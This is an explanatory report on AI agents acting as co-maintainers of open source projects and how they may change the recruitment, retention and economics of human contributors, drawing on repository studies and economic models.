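# AI co-maintainers and the human contributor base of open source software

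## How open source projects recruit maintainers, and what AI co-maintainers do

Anyone may read, use, change and share the source code of open source software. Volunteers write some of this code, and employees of companies that depend on it write much of the rest. Every project has one or more maintainers, who have the authority to accept changes and are responsible for the project's upkeep. A small group usually does much of the work on a project. *Do Good, Stay Longer?* (Ouf, Mohamed and Guizani, 2026) analysed 3.5 million commits (recorded changes) in 375 projects and found that two people accounted for half of the commits in the median conventional project.

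Maintainers change jobs, lose interest or burn out, and few projects can advertise for a replacement. Most new maintainers started as outside contributors who submitted a small fix. Projects have begun to give some of the maintainers' work to AI agents, which are language-model systems that can read a project's files, take actions and check the results. Some people expect this to shrink the supply of future maintainers, while others expect it to relieve overworked maintainers and let more people take part.

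### One pull request, from opening to merge or refusal

Much open source work happens on GitHub, a site that stores a project's code and the discussion around it. Suppose a programmer finds that a library she uses at work misreads some dates. She files an issue, a public report of a bug or a request on the project's page. Even if she has programmed for twenty years, she is a newcomer to this project, because the word refers to someone making a first contribution to a given project. If she had no bug to report, she could search for the label "good first issue", which maintainers put on tasks that suit newcomers.

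She then copies the code, corrects it and opens a pull request, a proposed change that a maintainer will merge into the project or decline. The next steps differ between projects. Nicholas Tindle, an engineer at AutoGPT, an open source tool for building AI agents, described his project's steps in an interview for GitHub's *Your contributors are AI-first now. Is your project?* The pull request has to follow a template. Automatic checks run the tests, and nobody can merge the change if the tests exercise too little of the code. The contributor must also sign a licence agreement, which settles the project's right to use her work. If she has not signed after a week, the maintainers close the pull request and invite her to reopen it once she has.

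Then she waits for a first reply, and the time this takes is called the first-response latency. Eventually a reviewer reads the change and comments on it, and she revises it. *Reviewing Career Paths of the OpenStack Developers*, by van Wesel, Lin and colleagues, describes how OpenStack, a cloud-computing system that more than 500 companies build together, runs this stage by vote. An ordinary reviewer may vote between −1 and +1. Only core reviewers, who are in effect OpenStack's maintainers, may cast a +2, which lets the change in, or a −2, which blocks it.

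A project's merge rate is the share of pull requests it accepts. A project may refuse a pull request for reasons other than bad code. Tindle told GitHub that AutoGPT now almost never gets pull requests that don't work, but it does get working ones that don't fit its plans. SQLite, a widely used database, accepts bug reports from outsiders but no code.

Whether a newcomer contributes again matters more to the supply of maintainers than whether her first contribution is merged. A newcomer who never returns is a one-time contributor. Retention is the share of newcomers who contribute again within a stated period. A newcomer who stays active for years is a long-term contributor, though the threshold varies by study.

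### The onion, and how few people reach its centre

Researchers usually describe the path from stranger to maintainer with an onion model. Nakakoji and colleagues proposed it first, with eight roles, according to *Classifying Developers into Core and Peripheral* (2016). Later versions have fewer layers. *Unveiling Elite Developers' Activities in Open Source Projects* (2019) lists five, from the center outward: core developers, internal contributors, external contributors, issue reporters, and people who only use the software. A user reports a bug, later sends patches, and becomes known to the established developers, who eventually accept her into the core.

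*A Methodological Framework for Socio-Cognitive Analyses of Collaborative Design* (2006) traces step by step how a newcomer, Fred, joined the development of the Python programming language. He began by watching the developers' discussions, then reported bugs, suggesting patches with his reports, and obtained the right to change the code directly. He went on to take on a module of his own, defend it in public, and win the core members' approval to include it, a success that very few people matched.

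The outer layers give the core a place to vet people before promoting them. They also keep the project alive. Nakakoji and colleagues argued that if no new members of GIMP, an image editor, aspired to join the core, development would stop on the day the existing core left. *Exploring the Impact of Socio-Technical Core-Periphery Structures in Open Source Software Development* (2010) repeats their argument, but it also reports that most developers of GNOME, a desktop system for Linux, had changed the code before they posted a bug report, so they had not come in through the outer layers in the expected order. *CROSS* (2024) adds that some occasional volunteers don't want to move inwards. According to that paper, the onion describes a community at one moment fairly well, but not the path an individual takes through it.

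Few contributors to open source projects stay for long. *A large scale study of long-time contributor prediction for GitHub projects* (Bao, Xia and colleagues, 2019) covers 917 of the most popular projects on GitHub, with data up to September 2017. Of the 75,046 contributors who had joined early enough to judge, 9,238 (12%) stayed for more than a year. Of the 26,698 who had joined early enough for the three-year measure, 1,577 (6%) stayed for more than three years. These shares overstate long-term involvement because the study measured only the gap between a person's first and last commit. Somebody who made two small changes three and a half years apart counts as a long-term contributor.

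Ouf and colleagues used a stricter test. They counted contributors as core while they belonged to the smallest group whose commits made up 80% of the project's total, and they excluded anyone who reached the core in a project's first twelve weeks, since those are mostly founders. Of 92,721 contributors, 8,812 (9.5%) ever reached the core. In conventional projects, about 5% did so within a year. In the median conventional project, 56.6% of contributors contributed only once, compared with 25.1% in the median project with a social mission, such as software for health workers. The loss of newcomers varies a good deal with the kind of project, although people who choose social-mission projects may also differ from the start.

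Core status in this sense measures how much code a person writes, not how much authority they have. In conventional projects, only 3.2% of the people who reached the core already had the right to change the code directly. The OpenStack figures measure authority, and they are lower. Van Wesel and colleagues found that 3% of developers became reviewers, and 37% of those became core reviewers. Of the core reviewers, 56% reached that rank within one release cycle, or about six months, which does not look like slow progress through layers. They suspect that developers and reviewers are largely separate groups, and that companies encourage their own staff to become core reviewers.

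### What an AI co-maintainer does

Projects automated some upkeep long before language models. A rule-based bot performs fixed steps, such as updating dependencies (the outside packages a project relies on) or closing inactive issues. An AI co-maintainer is an AI agent that does maintainers' work in a project, and it can handle free text and unfamiliar code. GitHub now sells the idea as a feature of the site: under the name Agentic Workflows, which GitHub (2026) opened to public preview in June, maintainers write instructions in ordinary language and an agent carries them out when something happens in the project. The tasks that projects hand over include these:

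- Labelling issues. *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* (2026) quotes one project's instructions, under which the agent must judge how severe a bug is and apply exactly one priority label.
- Finding duplicates and sending first replies. Apache Magpie, an open source library of ready-made agent instructions that the maintainers of the Apache Airflow project use, covers checking a new report against old ones, reproducing the failure and drafting the response.
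- Reviewing. Kubernetes, a system for running software across many machines, brought an AI reviewer named CodeRabbit into a few of its projects in mid-2026, according to Kubernetes' *Open source maintainership in the age of AI* (2026).
- Fixing, which in Magpie's case means a patch together with a test that would catch the bug if it came back.
- Backporting, or carrying a fix from the newest version to older ones that people still use. Madelyn Olson, a maintainer of the Valkey database, explained in Techstrong TV's *AI Agents Ease Open Source Maintainer Burdens* that her project supports five or six old versions at a time. A script used to copy the fixes that applied cleanly and left the rest to a maintainer. Agents now work on the rest.
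- Releasing: verifying a release candidate, preparing the vote on it and drafting the announcement.

Maintainers usually restrict what the agent can do. Magpie's agents need a person's approval before they write anything outside their own workspace. Of the instructions that *Specifying and Maintaining Agentic Workflows* examined, 76.7% limit which files or repositories the agent may touch or which kinds of change it may make.

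Human oversight can still be thin where agents also write the code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 84.0% of the agent-written pull requests it studied in popular projects had either no recorded review or reviews by agents only. Some maintainers will have read the changes without leaving a comment, so the share that no human read is lower by an unknown amount. *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests* (2026) found 47,259 pairings in which one company's agent reviewed a patch by another's, with GitHub's Copilot as the reviewer in 21,022 of them.

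### Agents that work for the project, and agents that work for the contributor

An AI co-maintainer does the project's work, while many other agents do a contributor's work. Our programmer with the date bug, for example, could have asked such an agent to write her patch and open the pull request. The same software may do both, since Copilot reviews patches and writes them, but the effects on newcomers may differ. A contributor's agent lets more people send more code, which maintainers have to review. A co-maintainer relieves them of reviewing, but newcomers may then deal with a machine instead of a person.

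Kubernetes has separate rules on AI for maintainers and contributors. Maintainers test AI reviewers for their own use. Contributors must disclose AI help, may not list an AI as co-author, and must answer reviewers' comments themselves. Maintainers close a pull request if the contributor cannot explain the change.

Most research concerns contributors' patches. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, for example, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed 6,774 merged pull requests by five coding agents and found that the odds of a follow-up fix within 30 days were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. This finding doesn't show what happens to newcomers when an agent answers them. *On Autopilot?* (2026) comes closer because it examines who submits the patches. People with no earlier ownership of the project's code opened 67.5% of AI-assisted pull requests, a modestly higher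 share than the 61.0% for pull requests by humans alone.

The remaining 32.5% came from people who already owned code in the project. When a maintainer among them hands a bug to an agent and merges the result, that is co-maintenance. A dataset of agent-written pull requests mixes this work with submissions from strangers, so conclusions about co-maintainers from such data need care.

### How many projects use agents

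The same mixture affects the adoption figures. In *Agentic Much?*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) examined 128,018 GitHub projects on 21 February 2026, each with at least ten stars (users' bookmarks), 5,000 lines of code, 100 commits and recent activity. They searched for traces that agents leave: instruction files such as CLAUDE.md, mentions of those files in the list of what a project keeps out of its shared code, co-author lines in commits, and the branch names and labels of pull requests. Instruction files or mentions of them appeared in 12.08% of projects. Traces in commits and pull requests added another 12,951 projects, bringing the total to 22.20%.

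Their upper estimate of 28.66% includes an adjustment for hidden use. Only 61.03% of the projects with agent files also had visible agent commits. If the same proportion holds for projects that use agents but have no such files, the 11.51% detected through commits alone becomes 11.51% / 0.6103, or about 19%. Robbes and colleagues call this estimate very rough, since users who hide every trace may be more or less common than this calculation implies.

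*Agentic Very Much!* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) reports that a rerun in early April put adoption in the same sample at between 26.46% and 32.89%, about four points higher than six weeks earlier. Among projects created after late August 2025, adoption was between 71.83% and 76.15%. These rates are for tools that mostly write code. CodeRabbit, the most popular of the specialised tools, accounted for less than 2% of the agent commits in the February data, and when two of the researchers checked 400 of the flagged files by hand, only 13 dealt mainly with code review. An agent that only labels issues or posts replies might leave none of these traces.

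Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, searched much more widely, covering more than 180 million repositories on GitHub and elsewhere. They looked for four kinds of trace: an agent's own account, a signature in the commit message, a tag on the author's name, and instruction files alone. Between December 2025 and April 2026 they found 315,426 projects with at least one commit bearing an agent's mark. Within those projects, agents' share of commits (excluding ordinary bots) rose from 1.6% in December to 6.7% in March. These projects are a tiny share of the 180 million repositories because the census includes the small and idle ones that Robbes and colleagues filtered out.

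The census is most valuable for showing how much a single detection method can miss. Searching for the agent's own account, a common method, found 28,154 commits by Anthropic's Claude Code up to late 2025, while all methods together found 850,157. OpenAI's Codex had only 843 identifiable commits, although a separate dataset contained 814,522 of its pull requests. Any adoption figure based on a single kind of trace is therefore likely to be far too low.

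### Four routes from agents to the contributor base

Neither count shows whether agents bring people in or keep them out. Agents could do either by changing the replies people get, the supply of easy tasks, what people learn, or maintainers' reasons to spend time on newcomers.

A first pull request can now get a reply within minutes. The Kubernetes project considers this a benefit because contributors get a quick check without waiting for a maintainer. But a newcomer who receives an instant list of defects has still not had contact with anyone from the project, and it is unclear how much of a first reply's value comes from its speed.

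Agents can most readily take the easy tasks that newcomers start with. Valkey used to keep a list of good first issues for people who asked how to start. Olson told Techstrong TV that outsiders' agents began to pick these up and submit fixes, which defeated the purpose: "We care that someone's learning about the process." The project has become more protective of the list. An AI co-maintainer that fixes small bugs could also use up these issues, but it could instead help newcomers get started. Apache Magpie, for example, includes instructions for finding a newcomer a suitable first issue and explaining the code around it.

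Small tasks are also how people learn a project. Among contributors who reached the core, Ouf and colleagues found that those whose activity started low and grew took a median of 21 weeks to get there, against 51 to 60 weeks for those whose activity started high and declined. This fits the idea that patient learning leads to success but can't show that it does, because the comparison covers only people who succeeded. Agents take away some of the practice when they write the patch, but they may speed up learning when they explain the code. Olson has seen engineers from Apple get to know Valkey faster with their own agents, though they were experienced and also had a good deal of direct help from the maintainers.

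Maintainers' reasons to invest in newcomers may be the hardest of the four to observe. Reviewing a beginner's patch can take longer than writing the fix, and maintainers put up with that partly because a few beginners later share the load. Agents lower the value of the patch itself. Olson says that if somebody has merely pointed a standard agent at an issue, the maintainers could do that too, probably a little better and faster. Tindle is more welcoming and told GitHub that such patches are "somebody else paying for your compute", but he adds that whoever merges one has to maintain it forever, and he thinks it is legitimate for maintainers to close the pull request and build the fix themselves. If agents took over the upkeep too, a maintainer would have less need of a successor, at least until she wanted to leave. Agents would also free hours that she could spend teaching newcomers, though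 Olson says she has been enjoying the extra time to write more code.

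## Economic arguments for and against erosion

A maintainer who coaches a newcomer spends time now in the hope of a return years later, and newcomers need their own reasons to contribute. Most arguments about whether agents will erode the contributor base concern either the maintainer's decision to coach or the newcomer's decision to contribute, and each argument rests on assumptions that could be wrong.

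### A first review as a bet on the contributor

The Zig programming language project bans AI-written contributions, and *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban* (Cro, 2026) gives the economic reason. Cro works for the foundation that develops Zig. Even with more pull requests than they can review, Zig's maintainers try to help newcomers improve imperfect ones rather than drop them. Coaching a newcomer often takes more effort than writing the fix, but most of a contributor's value comes later, once the maintainers trust her and she produces more. Cro compares this to poker, where "you play the person, not the cards". He gives two examples of contributors who proved worth the effort. Ryan Liptak's work lets Zig users set the icon of a Windows program, and Cro says he wouldn't know how to put a price on what Frank Denis did for the cryptography library.

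Reviewing a first pull request is worth a maintainer's time if b + pV > c. Here c is the hours she spends on it, b is the hours the patch saves her, p is the chance that its author becomes a regular contributor, and V is the hours of maintainers' work that a regular contributor saves over the years. Suppose, with invented numbers, that c is 3 hours, b is 1, p is 5% and V is 100. The patch alone loses the maintainer two hours, but including the chance that its author becomes a regular contributor raises the expected saving to 1 + 5 = 6 hours.

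Agents can make this a losing bet in two ways. If people who let an agent write their first patch stay less often, p falls, and at 1% the same 3-hour review returns only 2 hours. If the maintainer has cheap agents of her own, b falls because she could have had the patch in minutes, and V falls because agents would also do some of the regular contributor's later work. With p back at 5%, b at 0.1 and V at 50, the review returns 2.6 hours, so she would lose time by coaching even a newcomer who wrote every line without an agent. Agents may also lower c by catching routine defects before she looks, and if c fell to 2 hours the review would be worthwhile again. The inequality therefore doesn't settle whether coaching is worthwhile, but it does show that a ban on AI-written patches would protect only p and would not stop b and V from falling.

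Cro bases his case for a low p on Zig's experience. The project received patches that would not compile, first pull requests 10,000 lines long, and submissions from people who denied using a language model and then pasted its mistaken answers into the discussion. He accepts that someone could use a model and still be a good contributor, but he thinks it is "simply irrational for us to bet on LLM users" when there are plenty of other applicants without that risk. This argument depends on a surplus of applicants, which a small library that gets three outside patches a year doesn't have. Cro gives no retention figures for either group, so the difference in p is his impression.

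There is some doubt about how often Zig's maintainers still make such bets. Cro concedes that the team already lacked the capacity to keep up with pull requests, that good ones went unreviewed for long periods, and that AI then made the shortage worse. In a forum thread with the same title as the essay, *Contributor Poker and Zig's AI Ban*, one observer of the project concluded that a report of a simple bug gets noticed sooner than a simple fix, and guessed that the team finds it easier to make the fix itself.

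Robles and German (2026), in *You can contribute if you*, explain why p has become harder to judge. Preparing a patch used to take enough time and effort that many attempts never became submissions. Anyone who did submit one had shown some commitment, so a maintainer could reasonably think the contributor worth nurturing even if the patch was weak. AI has removed much of that filter while increasing the work of evaluating patches, according to *AI Slop is DDoSing Open Source* (2026).

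Other signals of commitment remain. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 239 people with code review experience and found that they did not reject AI-written pull requests outright. Their willingness to review depended on whether the change had a limited scope, a rationale that fitted the project, real testing, and a contributor who answered questions and would maintain the code after it was merged. With newcomers, they gave more weight to conduct during the current review than to the person's profile. These are stated intentions, which may differ from what reviewers do in practice. If reviewers do act on them, a maintainer can still tell a promising newcomer from a careless one, but only after spending part of c.

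### What contributors get out of it

Lerner and Tirole (2002), in *Some Simple Economics of Open Source*, use ordinary labour economics to explain why skilled programmers would work on a public good for free. A programmer takes part if her immediate and delayed payoffs add up to more than zero. The immediate payoff is the value of fixing something she needs fixed, plus the pleasure of the work, minus the value of the time she takes away from her job or studies. The delayed payoff consists of future job offers or access to investors, and recognition from other programmers. Lerner and Tirole group career and recognition benefits as the signalling incentive, because both depend on showing talent to an audience.

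Agents make the first of these rewards, the fix itself, much easier to get. The programmer with the date bug can have a patch in minutes, which ought to produce more patches from users like her. But she no longer has much reason to submit it. Reapplying a private change to every new version of a library used to be tedious, and getting the project to accept the change removed the need. An agent can now reapply it each time. Bun, a tool for running JavaScript and at the time perhaps the best-known program written in Zig, is a large-scale example of keeping a private copy. Willison (2026) reports that Bun's developers made compilation four times faster in their own copy of Zig and did not plan to offer the change back, citing the ban. A core contributor to Zig replied that the project would have declined the patch anyway because it affected the language's design. The case therefore can't show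 how much a ban harms a project, but it does show a heavy user meeting its own needs outside the project.

Lerner and Tirole, drawing on economic theory, say the signalling incentive is stronger when the relevant audience can see the performance, when effort has more effect on performance, and when performance reveals more about talent. Agents plausibly weaken all three conditions. A good patch is harder to notice among many more patches, and extra effort changes the result less if the agent does most of the work. The third condition is the worst affected. Lerner and Tirole thought open source had an advantage over company work here, because outsiders could see whether a task was hard and whether the programmer had solved it cleverly. An employer who looks at a merged patch today can't be sure how much of it the applicant understood. She might give more weight to things an agent can't supply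 so easily, such as a record of several years' responsibility for part of a project. That would make a first patch less rewarding and increase the reward for staying.

*Career Concerns As Public Good* (Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, 2024) estimates how much the signalling incentive adds to open source activity. It followed some 22,900 GitHub users who moved to a new place between 2015 and 2021, about a third of whom changed jobs at the same time. In the months of job search before the move, the job changers were about 12% more active in open source than people who moved for other reasons. Assuming that a job lasts three years on average, the paper attributes 4.9% of all open source activity to signalling around job changes. By this estimate, total activity would fall only slightly if agents destroyed the signal altogether. Recruitment might fall more, since much of the effect came from people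 contributing for the first time. The extra work also went to projects that other users bookmarked and copied less, which suggests that projects would lose more future contributors than useful code. The estimate leaves out people who build a reputation steadily over years, and it predates coding agents.

Lerner and Tirole also argue that programmers want an audience, so they prefer projects that they expect others to join. The same project can therefore flourish or stay empty depending on what people expect, and a modest loss of visible human activity could in principle tip it from the first state to the second. In the working-paper version, *The Simple Economics of Open Source* (2000), they add that a leader who wants to attract programmers should perhaps not do too much of the job himself, and should leave challenging problems to others. When Linus Torvalds first announced Linux, he stressed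 how much creative programming it still needed. An AI co-maintainer that cleared the whole backlog would remove that attraction, but one that did only the dull work might make the project more attractive, if newcomers can manage the hard problems that remain.

Learning is the remaining reward for contributing. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck cite earlier survey research in which learning and career motives were especially important to novices. Whether agents help or hinder learning depends largely on whether they explain the code or write the patch. *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) treats skill development and knowledge transfer between collaborators as separate channels. Someone who learns from an agent gains a skill without meeting anyone in the project, which hurts her chances of promotion because maintainers promote people they know.

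### When users stop meeting the project

The most formal argument for erosion is in *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (Koren, Békés and colleagues, 2026), which models how the spread of vibe coding affects the supply of open source packages. In vibe coding, a user describes what she wants and an AI agent builds it, choosing and combining open source packages. She may never learn which packages it used.

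In one economic model, a developer pays to build a program before she knows how good it will be, then releases it if the reward from its users covers a fixed cost of packaging, documentation and upkeep. That reward is the number of users times a reward per user, which represents reputation, job leads, consulting work and sales. In equilibrium, the number of released packages is proportional to the reward per user and inversely proportional to the fixed cost. Developers also build new software out of existing packages, so a larger stock of packages makes the next project cheaper and draws in more developers. When the stock shrinks, new projects become more expensive and fewer developers join.

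In Koren and colleagues' model, AI makes packages easier to use, which lowers the cost of building new ones, but it also diverts users away from projects' pages. They assume that the reward per user falls in proportion to the share of use that goes through AI, so if that share is 70%, the reward falls by 70%. The share depends on how productive AI-mediated use is compared with direct use, and on how readily people switch between the two. When switching is easy and the two are about equally productive, a small improvement in AI moves a large share of users.

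The result depends on who uses AI. If only developers do, and end users still read the documentation and report bugs, costs fall and the reward per user does not change. Using the paper's preferred parameter values (and the lower of its two figures for ease of switching) with an AI share of 70%, the formulas give 16% more projects started and 5% higher average quality. The number released does not change, so the additional projects stay on their developers' machines or attract no users. If end users switch as well, the number of released packages falls to 30% of its old level, the number of projects started falls to about 26%, and users end up roughly 36% worse off despite the better tools. Lower development costs don't make up for this because, in this model, developers' decisions to start projects respond much more strongly to rewards than to costs. The number of projects started would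 hold steady only if the reward per user fell by no more than about 11%. For that, AI-mediated users would have to bring in 84% of what direct users bring, or 84% of maintainers' rewards would have to come from sources that don't depend on how people use the software.

The credibility of this argument depends mainly on its assumption about rewards. Koren and colleagues support it with the case of Tailwind CSS, a toolkit for styling web pages. Its creator reported that visits to the documentation had fallen about 40% since early 2023 and revenue close to 80%, although the software was more popular than ever. But Tailwind's business relied on visitors to its documentation, while many projects rely on contributors who are paid a salary. Koren and colleagues cite a survey that estimated organisations' contributions to open source at $7.7 billion a year, mostly in employees' time. They judge that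 such support falls well short of the required 84% in many parts of open source, but they don't measure that share. Their closest figure is for a different share, that of large enterprises in the market for open source services, which was 69% in 2022.

Koren and colleagues also assume that the fixed cost of release and upkeep stays constant, which matters more for co-maintainers because they could reduce it. If that cost and the reward both fell by 70%, the formula would give as many released packages as before, so the headline collapse in variety depends on this assumption. The number of projects started would still drop to about 30% of its earlier level, and average quality would still fall by about a third.

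The model also has no contributors. Each package has a single developer, and Koren and colleagues say they leave out collaboration within teams because they expect its effect to be marginal. The model therefore describes the supply of packages, and the supply of future maintainers only by extension. That extension depends on the outer layers of the onion, since people who never visit a project can't report a bug, and people who never report a bug may never send a patch. The evidence from GNOME weakens that link, since most developers there had changed code before they reported anything. The lack of contributors also matters for the remedy that Koren and colleagues propose, in which AI companies would share subscription revenue with maintainers according to use, much as Spotify pays musicians. These payments could restore the reward for owning a package, but they would not bring back users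 who might have become contributors.

### Less toil, cheaper entry and fewer hands

Optimists can accept much of this and still expect a healthier contributor base. They say agents take over tedious work, so fewer maintainers quit; make a first contribution easier, so more people try; and let each maintainer do more, so a project needs fewer maintainers.

The claim about quitting holds if toil causes a good part of the departures and if the hours saved don't go straight into reviewing other people's agent-written patches. On entry, Robles and German point out that AI can help people understand unfamiliar code, express their ideas more clearly and prepare submissions that would otherwise have been too hard or too slow. Some of the people this lets in were held back by a lack of time or confidence and would make good contributors, but others lacked interest, and the effort once required usefully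 screened them out. The number of newcomers can therefore rise while the share who stay falls, and the number of maintainers a project gains depends on the product of the two.

The claim that fewer people can maintain more has the best data. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) combined public GitHub activity with Microsoft's internal records for more than 100,000 developers. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer in the same calendar week a year earlier, which avoids a control group containing unrecorded AI users. With all generations of tools up to autonomous agents, commits rose by 180%, but the number of projects each developer worked on rose by only 50%, and releases by 30%. The gains were larger for less active developers, which fits the claim about entry.

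Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinkage to the human work that remains after the code is written, such as reviewing a pull request or preparing a release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This elasticity measures how easily one input can replace another, and a value so far below 1 means that each is of little use without the other. In their standard production function, if code and human effort start out equal and have equal weight, even an unlimited supply of code raises output by only about 26%.

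This weakens the idea that agents which write code will let a few people run everything. It applies less to co-maintainers, whose tasks include the review and release work that caused the bottleneck. Demirer and colleagues note that the constraint could loosen if AI produced code that needs less review or took over later stages. Their data end in 2026, when agents were already opening whole pull requests but humans still reviewed them before merging, at least in the production process that they model. The faster projects hand review to AI as well, the less the 30% figure will describe them. Maintainers would then also have less need to bet on newcomers, so the optimists' argument and Cro's argument both rest on AI taking over review.

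### A worked illustration: inflow, conversion and departures

These arguments push different quantities in different directions, and a simple calculation shows how they combine. Call the group of maintainers the core. Each year it gains the newcomers who join it and loses the members who leave. Its size settles where the two balance:

core size = newcomers per year × conversion rate ÷ yearly departure rate

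The conversion rate here is the share of newcomers who eventually join the core. Suppose a project gets 200 newcomers a year, 2% of them join the core, and 10% of the core leaves each year. Then 4 people join the core each year, and its size settles at 4 ÷ 0.10 = 40. If agents reduce the number of newcomers to 150 and the conversion rate to 1%, only 1.5 people join each year, and the core shrinks toward 15. All of these numbers are invented, and the table starts every case from a core of 40.

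| Case | Newcomers per year | Conversion | Departures per year | Core after 2 years | Core after 10 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 200 | 2% | 10% | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Fewer newcomers, lower conversion | 150 | 1% | 10% | 35 | 24 | 15 |
| The same, and departures halve | 150 | 1% | 5% | 39 | 36 | 30 |
| Only departures halve | 200 | 2% | 5% | 44 | 56 | 80 |

The second row shows the erosion argument, the last row shows the argument from relief, and the third row combines them. With both effects, the core still shrinks by a quarter in the long run. To hold it at 40 with 1.5 people joining a year, departures would have to fall to 3.75% a year, an average stay of nearly 27 years. Relief from toil can make up for some lost recruitment, but hardly for a loss this large.

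A smaller core might be enough if each member got more done. Fifteen people would each have to do 2.7 times as much to match forty. Demirer and colleagues measured a rise in commits to 2.8 times the old level, which would just cover the gap. Releases rose only to 1.3 times the old level, which would leave the project at about half its former capacity. The better measure of maintenance depends on how much of the reviewing and releasing agents take on. The calculation also holds the rates fixed, but a shrinking core has fewer people to answer newcomers, so conversion could fall further.

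The two-year column matters most for reading the evidence, because few studies of AI agents can follow projects for much longer than that. After two years the cores have 35, 39, 40 and 44 members. Ordinary turnover could easily hide those differences, even though the cores are heading for sizes between 15 and 80. In the second row, the number of people joining falls by more than 60% as soon as the rates change, but after two years the core is only an eighth smaller. A short study that finds little change in the number of maintainers therefore provides almost no evidence about erosion. Studies need to count newcomers, the share of them who return and go on to join the core, and the members who leave. They also need to follow many projects for long enough to see these changes, because a single project gains only a few core members a year and newcomers who join the core usually take months to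 do so.

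## Repository studies of why contributors return after a first contribution

The way maintainers answer a first contribution may affect how many newcomers return. GitHub and similar sites keep a dated public record of every pull request, comment and decision, and researchers have used these records to compare newcomers who came back with those who did not. Most of the data predate coding agents, so they describe how projects treated newcomers before AI co-maintainers arrived.

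Suppose the programmer with the date bug opens her pull request, and within a minute a bot asks her to sign the licence agreement. Sixteen hours later a maintainer tells her that she has sent the change to the wrong branch, or version, of the code. She corrects this, and a week later he merges the patch. The speed of the first reply, the content of the replies and the outcome of the pull request could each affect whether she returns. People often confuse these three factors, partly because a project that looks after newcomers tends to do well on all of them. But a project can also do well on one and badly on another, since a curt refusal takes less time to write than a careful review.

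### Merged and declined pull requests

Legay, Decan and Mens (2018), in *On the impact of pull request decisions on future contributions*, collected the pull requests of Kubernetes, Ansible (a server automation tool) and Rails (a web application framework). They measured how likely contributors were to send another pull request to the same project after one was merged or declined.

| Project | Pull requests | Contributed again after a merge | Contributed again after a refusal |
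|---|---|---|---|
| Ansible | 27,000 | 85.6% | 73.0% |
| Rails | 22,000 | 83.9% | 69.2% |
| Kubernetes | 42,000 | 95.5% | 88.2% |

The share of authors who stopped was 1.9 to 2.6 times as high after a refusal as after a merge. All the retention percentages in the table are far above the usual rate for newcomers, apparently because they count pull requests, not people. Someone who sends fifty pull requests is counted fifty times, nearly always as having returned. The table therefore reflects regular contributors more than first-timers.

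Legay and colleagues also grouped contributors by the share of their earlier pull requests that the project had merged. In Ansible, 72.2% of those with more than two thirds merged sent another pull request within ten days, compared with 52.9% of the middle group and 31.5% of those with less than a third merged. The association was more modest in a regression that also accounted for the number of earlier pull requests and the time since the first. Each additional ten percentage points of merge rate was associated with a 5% to 8% higher rate of sending the next pull request, depending on the project.

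Early success with a bug report also predicts staying. In *Who Will Stay in the FLOSS Community?*, Zhou and Mockus (2015) used the issue trackers of GNOME and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, to estimate how each of nine measures of a newcomer's involvement and surroundings changed the odds of becoming a long-term contributor. Newcomers who reported an issue in their first month and got it fixed had twice the odds of those who did not. For someone with a 5% chance of staying, doubling the odds raises that chance to about 9.5%. The odds were lower in very popular projects and for newcomers who got little attention from their peers.

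The model predicted which newcomers would become long-term contributors with 38 times the precision of random guessing, and it also performed well on new data from Mozilla. But predicting who stays doesn't establish why they stay. Having a reported bug fixed may encourage a newcomer to stay, or it may only show that she writes clear reports about bugs that matter, as people who are going to stay probably do.

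If merges encourage people to return, advice that gets a first patch merged should also help with retention. In *From First Patch to Long-Term Contributor*, Turzo, Sultana and Bosu (2024) found 15 recommendations in the literature for how newcomers should choose, prepare and finish a task. Ten of the 16 studies behind these recommendations used only interviews or surveys. They then tested the recommendations against patches from 1,155 GitHub projects and five projects that use Gerrit, a code review system. Four recommendations were associated with higher odds of a first patch being accepted in most settings, and four with lower odds in most projects. For another four, the association depended on the type of project, and the remaining three were inconclusive or impossible to test.

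They also found three recommendations that suit only newcomers, and advise people to drop them once a project has accepted their first patch. They measured only acceptance, so the study gives no direct evidence about who returns. It does show that sensible-sounding advice often fails outside the projects it came from. An AI co-maintainer that gave every newcomer the same guidance could repeat this mistake across many more projects.

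### Pull requests that nobody finishes

Many pull requests never get a decision, or get one only after everyone has stopped paying attention. Legay and colleagues found that the longer a pull request stayed open, the more likely the project was to decline it. A pull request became more likely to be declined than merged after 5 days in Rails, 25 in Kubernetes and 28 in Ansible. They suspect that contributors know this and treat a long wait as a refusal, but they did not test whether waiting makes people leave.

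In *On Wasted Contributions*, Khatoonabadi, Costa and colleagues (2021) studied pull requests that their contributors abandoned. They identified 4,450 (1.7%) of 265,325 pull requests by outside contributors to ten large projects as abandoned. GitHub does not label abandoned pull requests, so they excluded those that had been merged or that the contributor had updated within the previous six months, then searched the comments on the rest for phrases such as "no response" or "inactivity". A manual check of 100 results found seven mistakes. The method misses abandoned pull requests if nobody commented on the inactivity, so 1.7% probably understates how often contributors abandon them.

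Contributors were more likely to abandon a pull request if they were novices, if the change was complex, or if either they or the other participants had posted more than three replies. More discussion is not always encouraging, since each comment may be a request for further work. Khatoonabadi and colleagues read 354 of the abandoned pull requests to find out why the contributors had stopped. The most common reasons were trouble with the maintainers' comments, a lack of review, failing automatic checks, and conflicts with other changes to the code. Abandoning a pull request does not necessarily mean leaving the project, since the contributor may later send another.

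In *Why Do Pull Requests Go Silent?*, Rahman, Akter and colleagues (2026) followed people afterwards. They collected 14,234 pull requests from 19 projects that use a stale bot, which by default labels a pull request after 60 days without activity and closes it after seven more. Human coders then read 1,500 of the general discussions. An explicit refusal explained only 0.13% of the stalls. In 17.8% the author and reviewers had had no real exchange, in 15.4% the author had stopped replying, and in 14.9% the reviewer had. The coders judged that a reviewer needed to act next in 32.9% of cases, the author in 20.3%, and both in 35.1%.

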